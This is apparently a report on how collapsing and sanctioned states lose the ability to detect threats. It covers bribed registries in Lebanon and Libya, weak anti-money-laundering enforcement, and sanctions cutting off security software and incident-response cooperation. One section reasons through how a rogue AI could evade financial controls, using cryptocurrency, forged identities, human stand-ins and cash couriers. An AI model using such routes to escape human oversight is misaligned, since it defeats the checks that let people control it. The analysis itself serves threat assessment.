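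Kofi's theory and the standard model agree that when pay collapses, officers who still expect their old income have a strong reason to make up the difference with bribes, but they differ on the effect of restoring salaries. In the standard model, higher pay raises the threshold for taking a bribe as long as there is some chance of punishment, whereas in Kofi's theory it may only raise the price of a bribe if officers' expectations rise with their pay. Ghana raised salaries without increasing enforcement, so its experience does not show what doing both would have achieved.

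The Ghana study has another limit as evidence about detecting threats. It included only trucks whose papers were in order, so the police were extorting money from drivers who had done nothing wrong. When a smuggler bribes an inspector to look away, both benefit and neither has a reason to complain, so p is lower than it is for extortion.

### Purchased inspections and records

An engineer told L'Orient Today of paying an employee of Lebanon's land registry $3,000 in 2018, before the crash, to register a $700,000 property at $150,000 (*Land registry in Mount Lebanon under judicial scrutiny*). The bribe was far above the highest threshold in the table, $1,940 for an official on full pay. It disabled the recording step by putting a false price in the state's own register.

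Bribery kept Lebanon's vehicle registry from recognising unsafe drivers and vehicles. More than a hundred employees were arrested from November 2022 onwards, and L'Orient Today's *Vehicle Registration Center to issue driving licenses for the first time* reports that some officials had sold licences without requiring an exam. The state uses the exam to identify people who cannot drive safely, and a police officer who later checks such a licence will see nothing wrong. Vehicle faults also went unrecorded. In August 2025 investigators caught another employee taking bribes to overlook them during inspections, according to LBCI's *Lebanon arrests employee for accepting bribes, several others detained* (2025).

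The crackdowns also damaged the records. Lebanon issued no new driving licences for more than a year, and The National (2023) found drivers using fake number plates and unregistered cars. Mount Lebanon's land offices closed in October 2022 during the prosecution of 124 officials, which left more than 50,000 registrations on hold, according to This Is Beirut. A state with few honest clerks may have to either keep a corrupt register running or go without one for a while.

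False records in Libya's civil registry can last for years. Prosecutors accuse a registry employee in Surman of conspiring to enter forged family records that gave 63 foreigners national identification numbers, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Scandal over civil registry fraud as Attorney General announces several investigations* (2025). The group drew grants meant for Libyan families between 2012 and 2025. Investigators found 598 such numbers in Sirte alone, Libya Update reports. Forged records from another office were used to obtain passports, a public-sector job and a vote, according to Libyan Express' *Libya detains foreign national over forged identity*. In November 2026, a senior prosecutor, Khalifa Ashour, told the Egyptian news outlet Vetogate that 34,000 entries were suspected forgeries.

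These reports do not always state that anyone paid a bribe, and an employee might forge a record for a relative or under threat. The effect on detection is the same, because officials recognise an impostor by checking the name against the register, which now contains the false identity.

Documentary Credit World's *Libyan Customs and Bank Officials Detained in LC Fraud Scheme* (2024) reports the detention of nine bank employees and 17 customs officials, including the head of the customs office at the Ras Jadir crossing between Libya and Tunisia, over an alleged fraud worth $246 million. If the allegations are true, the crossing had lost both reliable records and its usual way of reporting problems, because a junior officer who noticed something odd would normally have told the head of the office.

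Nobody has shown that any of these bribes let a new threat through, but an inspector who sells a waiver rarely knows what it covers. Someone avoiding import duty and someone moving dangerous cargo can both pay to skip the same inspection. A false record may also be worse than a missing one, because a gap can prompt questions, while a stamped form gives later officials a reason to stop looking. Most known cases come from prosecutors, so they come from places where somebody was still checking, and the least supervised offices may produce none.

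### What still restrains officials

Many officials refuse bribes that the model predicts they would take. Van Rijckeghem and Weder describe a rival "fair wage" theory, in which people who feel fairly treated pass up chances for corruption. A collapsed salary weakens this restraint, but not necessarily in everyone, and a few honest people can protect a procedure that needs several signatures. If 30 percent of officials are honest and a permit needs signatures from three officials chosen independently, the chance that all three can be bribed is about 34 percent. With one signature, it is 70 percent. An office that has lost most of its staff may therefore become easier to bribe because fewer people are left to sign, even if those who remain are as honest as before.

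The threat of prison matters more when pay is low. Prison reduces outside earnings, v, to zero. At p = 0.1, that roughly quadruples the threshold for an official paid $2,000, from $56 to $222, but raises it by only about 9 percent for one paid $19,000. Courts in divided Libya can still impose prison sentences. Alwasat reported in July 2026 that a registry employee in the southern city of Sebha received ten years for forging a family record.

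Lebanon has been less consistent. A senior civil servant told L'Orient Today that about 60 land registry employees were referred to prosecutors and inspectors in 2014 and that none went to prison. Lebanon Debate's *Employees Return Amid Corruption Charges* (2024) reports that 57 suspended vehicle registry employees were allowed back to work before the courts ruled, partly to revive revenue collection. In the formula, p is the chance that an official is caught and loses the job, so p is low in an agency that cannot afford to replace its suspects, even if its investigators are good.

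Political patrons can lower p further. Badil's *Public Disservice* cites a 2016 survey of more than 450 Lebanese public servants, most of whom were strongly aware that their careers depended on patronage. Competing patrons may sometimes expose each other's clients, but they can also make deals. In 1952 the finance minister blocked the economy minister's attempt to appoint loyalists, then made his consent conditional on posts for his own supporters. Patrons now have less to offer because the salaries of the jobs they hand out have lost their value, but it is unclear whether that makes their clients more honest or just more independent.

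Public exposure has had some effect. Lebanon's finance minister recalled all the land registry employees in Mount Lebanon, including some in hiding from arrest warrants, but reversed the decision after an uproar in the media. He sent in about 55 employees from another directorate instead, although LBCI reports that 32 suspended employees were still to assist them. Exposure also depends on people being willing to complain. In Hong Kong, corruption complaints tripled within two years after an independent commission was created in 1974, and the share made anonymously fell from two thirds to less than one third by 1980. At Beirut's port, customs brokers told State Security that employees had extorted money from them. L'Orient Today's *Three Beirut port employees arrested for bribery* describes the arrests that followed in 2026. The employees also admitted to waiving port fees for some brokers,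 who had less reason to report it.

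## Financial supervision and money-laundering controls in collapsing states

People who take bribes or smuggle goods have to keep the proceeds somewhere and usually want to spend them. Money-laundering controls are designed to detect attempts to disguise where money came from, so they can expose crimes that customs officers missed. Private companies, mainly banks, make the first checks, so a state can lose its ability to monitor payments when its banks fail, even if its own officials remain honest and keep working.

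### How the controls work

A bank has to identify its customers, ask what they do for a living, and find the beneficial owner of any company, meaning the person who really owns or controls it. It then checks whether payments match what the customer has told it. If they don't, the bank sends a suspicious-transaction report to the country's financial intelligence unit, which combines it with information from other banks and from its counterparts abroad, and passes serious cases to prosecutors. Police investigate these cases and courts try them.

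MENAFATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2023), an evaluation by the monitoring body for the Middle East and North Africa, describes a Lebanese case that went from a bank's suspicion to a prison sentence. The bank noticed that activity in a client's account had changed sharply and no longer matched the form the client had filled in. The client could not document the source of the money. Lebanon's financial intelligence unit, the Special Investigation Commission, examined the client's other accounts and found deposits of hundred-dollar bills with consecutive serial numbers. It froze the accounts, and its report reached prosecutors in May 2017. A court imposed a five-year prison sentence in July 2020.

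Nobody ever established what the original crime was. The bank only had to notice that the payments made no sense, without matching them to a known offence, which is encouraging for the detection of novel threats.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, writes the international rules against money laundering as 40 recommendations. The FATF and its regional partners grade each country on whether its laws follow the recommendations and, separately, on whether its system gets results. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to an action plan goes on the "grey list". The FATF does not call on banks to apply extra checks to these countries, according to its *grey list* (2026). It does call for extra checks on countries on the "black list", which were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in October 2026, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a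 summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. For North Korea, the FATF also tells governments to end correspondent relationships, in which one bank holds accounts and processes payments for a bank abroad.

### Lebanon's good laws and six convictions

Lebanon had most of the required money-laundering controls on paper but secured very few convictions. *Lebanon's mutual evaluation report on AML/CFT measures released by MENAFATF*, from the state news agency NNA, reports that the country was compliant or largely compliant with 34 of the 40 recommendations. MENAFATF counted 914 laundering investigations, 402 prosecutions and six convictions between 2017 and 2021. Defendants appealed at every stage, so some of the later cases may still have ended in a conviction.

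The police and other law enforcement agencies opened 632 of those investigations, and the Special Investigation Commission opened the rest.

| Year | Law enforcement investigations of underlying crimes | Law enforcement investigations of laundering | Laundering convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,306 | 172 | 2 |
| 2018 | 6,810 | 119 | 0 |
| 2019 | 7,104 | 138 | 1 |
| 2020 | 7,216 | 117 | 1 |
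| 2021 | 7,174 | 86 | 2 |

In Lebanon, investigations of the underlying crimes rose by 14 percent over the period, while laundering investigations halved. The largest yearly drop in laundering investigations came in 2018, before the economy crashed, so the crisis can explain only part of the decline. The evaluators found too few investigating judges and a lack of money and specialists. Lebanese officials also blamed the financial crisis, repeated strikes and the pandemic for the slow courts.

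Investigators had to request financial intelligence through the chief public prosecutor's office, and those working on terrorist financing waited too long for it. Although the state already knew of the danger, as it had at Beirut's port, its own risk assessment paid too little attention to the activities of what the evaluators call "a major local paramilitary organization", a description that fits Hezbollah.

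### When trade moves to cash

Banks held about 96 percent of the Lebanese financial sector's assets and filed most of the suspicious-transaction reports. After they blocked their customers' savings in 2019, people had good reason to keep money out of them. According to Blominvest Bank's *Can Lebanon Evade FATF Grey List Again* (2024), dollar cheques worth more than $3 billion a month cleared in 2019. Under a replacement mechanism that the authorities introduced later, the monthly average was $9 million, a fall of 99.7 percent. Some of that business moved to cash, some went through other bank payments, and some disappeared as the economy shrank from about $55 billion in 2018 to $21 billion in 2021.

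In the November 2026 MTV Lebanon article *3 سيناريوهات لمستقبل لبنان*, the economist Jassem Ajaka puts cash dealings at more than 45 percent of Lebanon's GDP. This figure may be several years old, because it is close to the World Bank's estimate for 2022 of $9.9 billion, or 45.7 percent of GDP. It is also not the share of payments made in cash, because the payments in an economy usually add up to several times its GDP.

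An unrecorded payment leaves nothing to report. Let s be the share of illicit money that passes through a business that keeps records, and q the chance that the business notices and reports it. The share that reaches the authorities is then

reported share = s × q

Suppose banks handle 80 percent of illicit payments and report 5 percent of those, so that 4 percent of all illicit payments are reported. If a banking collapse cuts the banks' share to 20 percent, the reported share falls to 2 percent, even if better training doubles the banks' reporting rate to 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, and banks probably handle a smaller share of illicit payments than of ordinary trade, because people with something to hide can choose cash.

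Banks in collapsing states also have more trouble recognizing suspicious deposits. The client whom the court convicted in 2020 stood out because an account had suddenly filled with hundred-dollar bills. Where honest shopkeepers also keep their savings in hundred-dollar bills, a bank has much less reason to find such a deposit strange.

Money changers also have to identify customers and report suspicions, so they could in principle take over some of the banks' work, but MENAFATF found that the smaller ones monitored transactions poorly. It also found that property dealers, notaries and gold dealers reported little. Informal transfer networks are even harder to supervise. In hawala, a customer gives cash to a broker in one city, and the broker's partner pays out the same sum in another. The two brokers settle later, so no bank sees a transfer from one customer to the other.

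Cryptocurrency leaves a public record of each transfer, but the record shows addresses instead of names. Investigators usually need the exchange where a person turned the tokens into ordinary money to connect an address to that person. If a street money changer does the swap and keeps no records, investigators may be able to trace the tokens only as far as the changer. Iraq, which the FATF added to the grey list in June 2026, still has to write a legal framework for crypto firms and improve its detection of informal transfers.

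Lebanon's financial intelligence unit kept working through the country's collapse. In 2023 it received 527 cases of suspected laundering, investigated 495 and had bank secrecy lifted in 96, according to a summary of its annual report by Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank. Beirut produced 95 suspicious-transaction reports, or 57.23 percent of the total, which implies about 166 for the whole country, or roughly three a week. Only nine came from the Bekaa, the valley along the Syrian border with a long history of smuggling. The Bekaa has fewer banks than Beirut, which probably explains some of the difference, but the lack of banks also weakens detection because it leaves hardly anyone to file reports.

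### Lebanon's position in late 2026

The FATF grey-listed Lebanon in October 2024 and decided on 19 June 2026 to keep it there, as Credit Libanais reports. The European Commission added Lebanon to the EU's list of high-risk countries in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Money laundering*. The EU listing is stricter because it obliges European banks to apply extra checks.

Lebanon has since changed some of its rules. Parliament loosened bank secrecy in April 2025, and that July the central bank barred licensed institutions from dealing with Al-Qard al-Hassan, a lender linked to Hezbollah. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam chairs a committee on the FATF's action plan. الأنباء's *سلام يترأس اجتماع متابعة خطة "FATF".. وتسريع الخطوات للخروج من القائمة الرمادية* (2026) reports that the central bank governor, the head of the Special Investigation Commission and the top public prosecutor all attended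 the committee's meeting in August 2026.

Lebanon has lacked enforcement more than new rules. The FATF's ten open demands include a sustained increase in investigations and court rulings, better use of financial intelligence, up-to-date records of who owns companies, and seizure of cash and gold carried illegally across the border. Ajaka also thinks Lebanon has to prove that it enforces its laws, and expects it to stay on the list.

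Algeria, Angola and Côte d'Ivoire joined the list with Lebanon in October 2024. Algeria left in June 2026 and Côte d'Ivoire that October, while Lebanon and Angola remain. International pressure seems to work better where courts and inspectors can respond to it, although four countries are too few to prove much.

Politics may also affect which countries are listed. Saida Online carried an October 2026 report from Al-Akhbar, a newspaper sympathetic to Hezbollah, that American officials had promised Lebanon that it would avoid the black list if it kept acting against Hezbollah and the cash economy. The finance minister, Yassine Jaber, reportedly told an international official that the measures demanded against Hezbollah's institutions were impossible, and that disarming the group by force looked easier. If the report is right, Lebanon's listing is partly a bargaining tool, so it is a poor measure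 of how well the country can trace money.

### Yemen and Afghanistan

Yemen has been on the grey list for much longer, because inspectors have never been able to visit and confirm that its reforms are real. Its action plan doesn't count as finished until they do. In June 2014 the FATF decided that Yemen had substantially completed the plan on paper, and said that the country had a fully working financial intelligence unit. That September the Houthi movement captured the capital, and the war that followed eventually split the central bank. In June 2026 the FATF was still publishing a statement about Yemen from February 2023, with the same praise for work completed in 2014. Syria has also been waiting for its visit since 2014.

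Conflict does not always prevent an inspection. In June 2026 the FATF decided that the Democratic Republic of the Congo was ready for one despite the long-running war in its east, and in October it removed the country from its grey list. But where inspectors cannot travel, a country's entry on the list continues to reflect the last available information. A foreign bank that reads the entry for Yemen, for example, learns about the institutions of a government that no longer controls its capital.

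Afghanistan left the Financial Action Task Force's grey list in 2017 and was on neither its grey list nor its black list in June 2026. Its financial intelligence unit, FinTRACA, is part of the central bank. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the central bank's governor fled, the United States blocked about $7 billion of its reserves, and foreign banks largely stopped handling Afghan payments. The authorities limited withdrawals to about $200 a week. The United Nations then flew in about $1.8 billion in banknotes over little more than a year to pay for aid. Afghans already relied heavily on hawala, and now had even less reason to use a bank.

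Financial intelligence units help to enforce United Nations sanctions, but the change of government also made this impossible for FinTRACA, which would have had to freeze the assets of its own superiors. The first Taliban cabinet included men under those sanctions, among them the prime minister and the interior minister. FinTRACA's staff might still pass on reports about ordinary fraud or kidnapping, and these events do not show how many reports they receive. But Afghanistan's absence from the lists does not mean that its controls are better than Lebanon's.

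### What foreign banks and crypto firms can still stop

A dollar payment from Beirut to a supplier in China normally passes through a correspondent bank with access to the American payment system. That bank can stop the payment and report it even if no one in Lebanon is monitoring it. Correspondent banks therefore give foreign governments some information about a collapsed state's trade. This information is limited because the correspondent bank sees the names in the payment message but relies on the local bank to have checked who the customers are.

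Ajaka describes foreign banks reducing their exposure to Lebanon, which leaves fewer channels for payments in dollars and euros. Some trade deals now require cash collateral of 100 percent or more. Each foreign bank's decision is reasonable, since it earns little from a Lebanese partner and risks a large fine. The combined effect may be bad for everyone, because people can still carry cash to make payments that banks refuse to handle. The FATF explicitly discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. It is hard to tell how much of Lebanon's cash use comes from this withdrawal, because the country's own banks had already driven their depositors away.

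Issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, can intervene more directly. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can block an address so that its tokens no longer move. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million belonging to Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange. Garantex shut down, but a successor called Grinex soon took over its customers. Freezing also depends on earlier detection. Tether can block an address in seconds, but someone first has to work out that the address matters, and the country may have lost the local police who might have noticed.

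### What a rogue AI would have to get past

Any account of how these controls would affect a rogue AI is inference. It would have no passport or face to show a bank, but it could hold cryptocurrency without either, because anyone who knows an address's secret key controls the funds. The first real obstacle would come when it tried to exchange tokens for ordinary money or pay a supplier that verifies its customers. It would then need a stolen or forged identity, such as one backed by the false records in Libya's civil registry, or a person willing to open an account.

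An AI could also open an account through a company. The bank would ask for the beneficial owner on a form designed for human owners. A paid stand-in who signed for an AI would look the same as one who signed for a smuggler, so ordinary fraud controls would have a fair chance of flagging the account even if nobody suspected an AI. But investigators might arrest the stand-in and consider the case solved. Lebanon's record is not reassuring, since five of its six laundering convictions were of people who laundered the proceeds of their own crimes, and none were of people who laundered money for someone else.

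In a cash economy, an AI would need human helpers to collect banknotes and carry them across a city, and any of them might steal the money or talk. But these helpers would be much harder to trace than people who used bank accounts. If the AI held stablecoins, the issuer could block its address even without knowing who controlled it. The AI could hold bitcoin instead, which has no issuer to block it, but it would still need a money changer and a courier to pay a landlord who accepts only cash.

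## Sanctions and access to security software, updates and warnings

Sanctions are restrictions on trade and finance that governments use to pressure other governments, and they can weaken a country's computer defences in three ways. The law may ban the sale of a security product there. Software companies, like foreign banks, also sometimes drop a whole country to avoid the risk of a fine, refusing even sales that the law allows, which is known as over-compliance. Finally, professional networks may exclude the country's experts, who then miss warnings about new attacks. A government can lift its own ban, but it cannot make a company return or make foreign experts share what they know.

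### One software flaw in two networks

Suppose a company announces a flaw in its mail server and releases a fix on day 0. Attackers begin exploiting the flaw on day 5. A network with normal access installs the fix on day 14, after 9 days of exposure. A network under sanctions cannot download the fix and gets it through a foreign reseller on day 90, after 85 days of exposure. The second network waits about six times as long for the fix but is exposed more than nine times as long, because neither network was exposed during the first five days.

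If attackers have a 1 percent chance of breaking into an exposed network each day, the chance of a break-in before the flaw is repaired is about 9 percent for the normal network and 57 percent for the sanctioned one. If a similar flaw appeared every 30 days, the normal network would be exposed 30 percent of the time, while the sanctioned network would always have two or three unrepaired flaws. All these numbers are illustrative.

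A warning can help even without the fix. If a foreign response team reports on day 6 that attacks have begun, administrators can disconnect the mail server and cut the exposure to one day, though they lose the use of the server. Such warnings are part of threat intelligence, shared information about attackers, their tools and the traces they leave. Administrators can also use those traces to find intruders who got in before the fix arrived, since installing it late does not remove those intruders.

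### What websites refuse to Cuba

The most detailed measurements come from Cuba, which has been under a US embargo since the 1960s. In May 2023, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested about 10,000 websites, nearly all from a list of the most popular, for *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (2024). They tried each site from a home connection in Cuba and from rented servers in the United States and Britain. About 6,400 worked from the rented servers, and 546 of those, or 8.5 percent, blocked the Cuban connection. To rule out Cuban censorship, which would stop a connection closer to Cuba than a website's own block would, the researchers traced how far each failed connection got. They excluded 14 failures that they attributed to censorship.

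Information security was among the 15 categories of website most affected by blocking in Cuba. The blocked sites included those of Barracuda, which sells email security, and GitLab, where programmers develop and share code. Of the 546 blocked sites, 480 gave no useful explanation. Some connections timed out, much as they would during a fault on Cuba's slow network. An administrator whose download fails may therefore not know whether the cause is sanctions, censorship, a broken cable or an attacker.

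The study has limits as evidence about security. It used a single connection in Cuba. Only 167 of the blocking sites mentioned complying with an embargo or sanctions, so some of the others may have had different reasons. It also tested websites rather than update servers, and a program already installed in Cuba may still get updates from a different address.

Other sanctioned countries may be worse off than Cuba. Ablove and colleagues cite an earlier study by McDonald and others, which found that 66 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked Cuba and that more blocked Syria, Iran and Sudan. That study counted only block pages from content delivery networks, the companies that host copies of websites around the world, so comparing its figure with the later count of 546 does not show how much blocking has increased.

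### Why exemptions often fail

US sanctions exempt many communication tools. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control issues general licences, which companies can use without applying for individual permission. Since 2010, one has covered internet communication with Cuba. Since September 2022, General License D-2 has allowed exports to Iran of software, services and hardware for personal communications such as chat and email, according to *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of unofficial Iranian app stores.

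Many companies do not use these permissions. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) describes websites that voluntarily block risky countries because the rules are complicated. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million. A company that earns $2,000 a year in Cuba would expect to lose money by staying if it thought the yearly chance of the maximum fine was above 0.2 percent, even before legal fees. A free service earns nothing there to offset the risk. In categories that the US government has tried to keep open, such as education and communication tools, 44 percent of the sites that blocked Cuba offered a free version. Yet Ablove and colleagues found no case of US authorities punishing a company for providing a free online service there.

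Foreign companies now have more reason to avoid dealing with Cuba. TRM Labs' *Cuba After EO 14404* describes an executive order of May 2026 that lets the United States sanction them for dealing with blocked Cuban parties. Even before the order, some of the sites blocking Cuba belonged to companies registered outside the United States, including the Bank of Montreal.

A supplier that is willing to serve a sanctioned country may still be unable to. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal do not work in Iran, so a customer there may have no way to pay for a permitted product. Google has blocked Iranian access to App Engine, a service that hosts other organisations' websites, and this also cut Iranians off from the education site Khan Academy. A security company that hosted its updates on such a service could lose its Iranian users without choosing to.

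The exemptions are also a poor fit for the offices that detect threats. They mostly protect ordinary people's ability to communicate, while governments are usually the target of sanctions. A messaging app clearly qualifies as a tool for personal communication, but a ministry's intrusion-detection software may not. Some software with strong encryption also remains banned. Access Now's *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023), which includes case studies of Iran, Myanmar and Sudan, criticises companies for making the harm worse by restricting more than sanctions require.

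People find ways around the blocks. Ablove and colleagues questioned ten Cubans, most of them comfortable with technology, and nine used tools to get past the restrictions. One said that this was considered illegal in Cuba, and another that it made the connection slower and more expensive. The Internet Society estimates that a VPN, which can hide a user's location, costs $5 to $6 a month in Iran, nearly double what many people there pay for mobile data. Unofficial app stores and pirated copies can supply the software, but each extra intermediary can delay an update or tamper with it. None of these studies measured how long a security fix takes to reach a sanctioned country, so the 90 days in the example is an assumption.

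### Russia after 2022

Russia lost many of its foreign security suppliers within weeks of invading Ukraine. Tech Newsday's *Avast Cybersecurity Firm Suspends Operations In Russia and Belarus* (2022) reports that the antivirus company withdrew all its products from both countries. Snyk, whose tools find flaws in software, cited new US export controls when it ended its contracts there and restricted even its free programs, according to DiMarino and Smith's *Snyk ceases business in Russia and Belarus* (2022). Fudo Security's *Termination of the Agreement* (2022) ended technical support immediately, though customers could keep products they had already installed.

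The block also prevents users in occupied Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk from connecting to their protected devices through the online control panel of Sophos, a British security company, according to Sophos' *Ukraine Crisis Resource Center*. The software on a device might still catch and record an intrusion, but an administrator who relied on the panel would not see the alert, so the reporting step of the detection chain would fail.

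The withdrawal was uneven. GitHub, the code-sharing site, restricted Crimea, separatist Donetsk and Luhansk, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria but not Russia, so *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (2024) could use Russian developers as a comparison group. Russia also stayed connected to foreign networks. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) examined routing records from exchanges, where networks pass traffic to each other. The London exchange had disconnected two large Russian operators, Rostelecom and Megafon, but the number of Russian routes there did not fall. Attackers abroad could therefore still reach Russian networks after many of the companies protecting those networks had left.

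Sanctions can also reduce the security of customers elsewhere. In March 2022 HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, shut down the programme of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It also froze payments for flaws already reported, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne kicks Kaspersky’s bug bounty program off its platform* (2022). Kaspersky's customers in many countries all benefited when outsiders found flaws in its software.

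### The suspension of Russian and Belarusian response teams

In March 2022 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main worldwide association for people who handle computer intrusions, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. CovertAction Magazine, which is strongly critical of US policy, reports that these included teams from eight Russian organisations, among them the central bank, Kaspersky and the national team RU-CERT.

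Serge Droz, who has chaired FIRST, said in *Global Incident Response* (2022) that sanctions had forced the forum to suspend its Russian colleagues. He objected, saying "you don't sanction medical supplies". The sanctions prohibited certain exchanges of technology, he explained, and a cautious lawyer might count a sample of malicious software as technology. Response teams routinely send each other such samples so that they can recognise the same attack.

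Droz's account of an earlier case shows how such a rule can keep warnings from the people at risk. In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. The intruder created false certificates that could be used to impersonate Gmail. In late August an Iranian user asked online why Chrome was showing a warning. Germany's national response team noticed the post and alerted its Dutch counterpart, and the investigation found that the Dutch government's own certificates were at risk. Most of the people targeted were in Iran, but according to Droz, Western teams left Iranians out of their discussions because contact could have broken sanctions.

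Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) argued that the suspension damaged trust among experts everywhere. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* explains that a voluntary United Nations norm protects response teams, and that UN guidance says states should not politicise them. CovertAction exaggerates in claiming that Russian businesses lost timely updates to their virus databases. Russia has antivirus companies that compile their own.

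Another argument for suspension is security. Recipients of a warning learn what the defenders know, and a team with ties to a hostile intelligence service could pass that to the attackers. Droz accepts that FIRST's members may trust Russian teams less than German or British ones but wants to keep working with the Russian teams. As a compromise, defenders could share the fix and the traces of an attack but not how they discovered it. They would still need a legal exemption if the traces included malicious software.

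In Europe, at least, the suspensions have lasted much longer than Kaspersky's word "temporarily" suggested. TF-CSIRT, a parallel European network, suspended RU-CERT on 28 February 2022 and still listed it as suspended in August 2026. FIRST's current position is less clear. Ransomware.live's *CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation*, a directory drawn partly from FIRST's data, still included several of the suspended teams in July 2026, but a listing does not prove that a team has regained its rights.

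FIRST has grown from over 600 teams in 2022 to more than 820, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026), so exclusion now cuts a team off from more colleagues. Russian experts have found partial substitutes. Zawya reports that Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, joined the response network of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which covers 27 countries. Some foreign teams may still help informally. Nobody seems to have measured whether Russian organisations now detect attacks later than they did before 2022.

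### Syria after the easing of sanctions

Syria could show how much of the damage disappears when sanctions are eased. Since 2 September 2025, US companies have generally been able to export ordinary civilian software there without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Syria* adds that the US government now presumes it will approve most other civilian exports. In August 2026, the United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. By then Congress had repealed the Caesar Act, which threatened foreign companies with sanctions for supporting certain government or infrastructure work, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Commercial Engagement with Syria* (2026).

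Products on the US control list still need a licence for export to Syria unless an exception applies, and sanctions continue against many individuals and groups. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advised software and cloud companies to keep checking who their customers were and to consider whether to block users by location. A company may have blocked Syria years ago, and someone there must decide to lift the block despite expecting little revenue from doing so. Repeating the Cuban test from Damascus would show how many sites still block Syrian users.

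Fully reopening access would let Syrian administrators obtain fixes from the manufacturer, but somebody would still have to find the neglected servers and install the fixes. A response team's skills and contacts would also take time to restore.

### Whether skilled hackers protect hospitals

Sanctions can weaken a country's cyber defences without preventing it from building a formidable hacking force, as Iran, Russia and North Korea have all done. A small, well-funded hacking unit can use pirated tools, work from abroad and succeed by finding one weak computer, whereas defenders have to keep thousands of computers up to date. If each of 100 hospitals independently has a 99 percent chance of installing a fix in time, there is only a 37 percent chance that all of them do.

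A state's skill at cyberattacks shows little sign of protecting the rest of the country. According to Droz, Russia suffered an attack on its space agency early in its full-scale war against Ukraine and complained of others on its infrastructure. An ordinary hospital is unlikely to be better protected than a space agency. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) does not include North Korea in its list of countries with a national response team. The list covers only teams visible in public databases, so North Korea may have a secret one, but a foreign expert with a warning would not know whom to call. Iran has a listed team, but Droz suspects that an Iranian state hacker carried out the DigiNotar attack to read citizens' email. Nobody has proved this, but it would mean that the state used its skill against people it could have protected.

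Offensive units can make defence harder. If a unit finds a flaw in widely used software, reporting it would protect the country's own hospitals but would also make the flaw less useful for attacks. A response team with close ties to intelligence agencies may also lose the trust of foreign colleagues. Droz cites Britain, which placed its national team within an intelligence service that had hacked the Belgian telecom company Belgacom.

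Hackers know how intruders work, so a government can assign them to protect a few important networks. Russia also has a large commercial security industry. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Information Security Industry Expands International Footprint* cites a forecast that the industry's domestic market will reach 700 billion rubles ($8.2 billion) by 2028. Sanctions may have helped these companies by driving out foreign competitors, even as other technology workers emigrated. Cuba has far less domestic capacity, and seven of the ten Cubans in the survey knew of no local alternative to the services that blocked them. A poor country under sanctions can therefore have much weaker defences than Russia even if its legal status is the same.

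## Rival governments in Yemen, Libya and Sudan

A foreign expert who wants to warn Yemen, Libya or Sudan of a threat faces two authorities that each claim to govern the country, whereas one who wants to warn North Korea may find nobody to call. Suppose a security company abroad discovers that intruders control a hospital's server in Aden, the port city where Yemen's internationally recognised government is based. The hospital gets its internet from YemenNet, the country's main provider, which the Houthi movement runs from Sanaa. The government in Aden has the legal authority to act and can send someone to the hospital, but it cannot inspect or block the traffic. YemenNet's engineers could block it within minutes, but the security company's own government may regard the Houthis as terrorists, as the United States does, and forbid the company to deal with them. The engineers might also use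 the information to break into the hospital's systems themselves.

The company's safest choice may be to write to the hospital, which can unplug its own server without permission from either government. That works for one machine with a known owner, but only YemenNet can repair the network itself after an attack.

Local staff also have to choose which of two rival ministries to tell about a danger, even in an office that has kept all its experts. A technician who reports to one may look disloyal to the other. If both ministries hear of the danger, they can issue contradictory orders or each wait for the other to act.

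### Yemen's networks run from Sanaa

McDowall (2026), in *Explainer-Untangling Yemen's complex civil war*, describes how Yemen's long-frozen war reignited in the summer as a spillover from the conflict between the United States and Iran. By 18 November the Houthis controlled the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and were besieging Taiz, the third-largest city. Six days later they were as close as 60 kilometres to Aden, according to Stewart and Azhari (2026), in *Houthis won't seize Aden, Yemeni government forces say*. The forces defending Aden are fragmented, as Reuters (2026) reports in *In Yemen's Aden, divided government forces prepare for a Houthi assault*. A warning that reaches the government may therefore not reach the unit in a position to act on it.

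Yemen's central bank split in 2016, when the recognised government moved the bank's head office to Aden and the Houthis kept the old one in Sanaa running. The Houthis later banned the new banknotes that the Aden bank had printed, and the rial now has a different exchange rate in each side's territory. In 2024 the Aden bank ordered commercial banks to move their head offices to Aden, then dropped the order under a UN-brokered deal. Banks that cannot obey both supervisors have little reason to report suspicious activity to either.

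The government has found it much harder to copy the telephone and internet system. It launched its own internet provider, AdenNet, in June 2018, according to the security company Recorded Future. Soon afterwards the industry news site CircleID (2018) reported the network analyst Doug Madory's observation that the country's internet was splitting along the battle lines. But The New Arab's *How the Houthis control Yemen's key digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that AdenNet has stalled and that the Houthi authorities in Sanaa still run the fibre network and the main international gateway, can monitor calls, and can cut off any province. Fahmi Al-Baheth, a technical researcher, told the outlet that the government could have independent infrastructure within a year if it made the necessary decisions.

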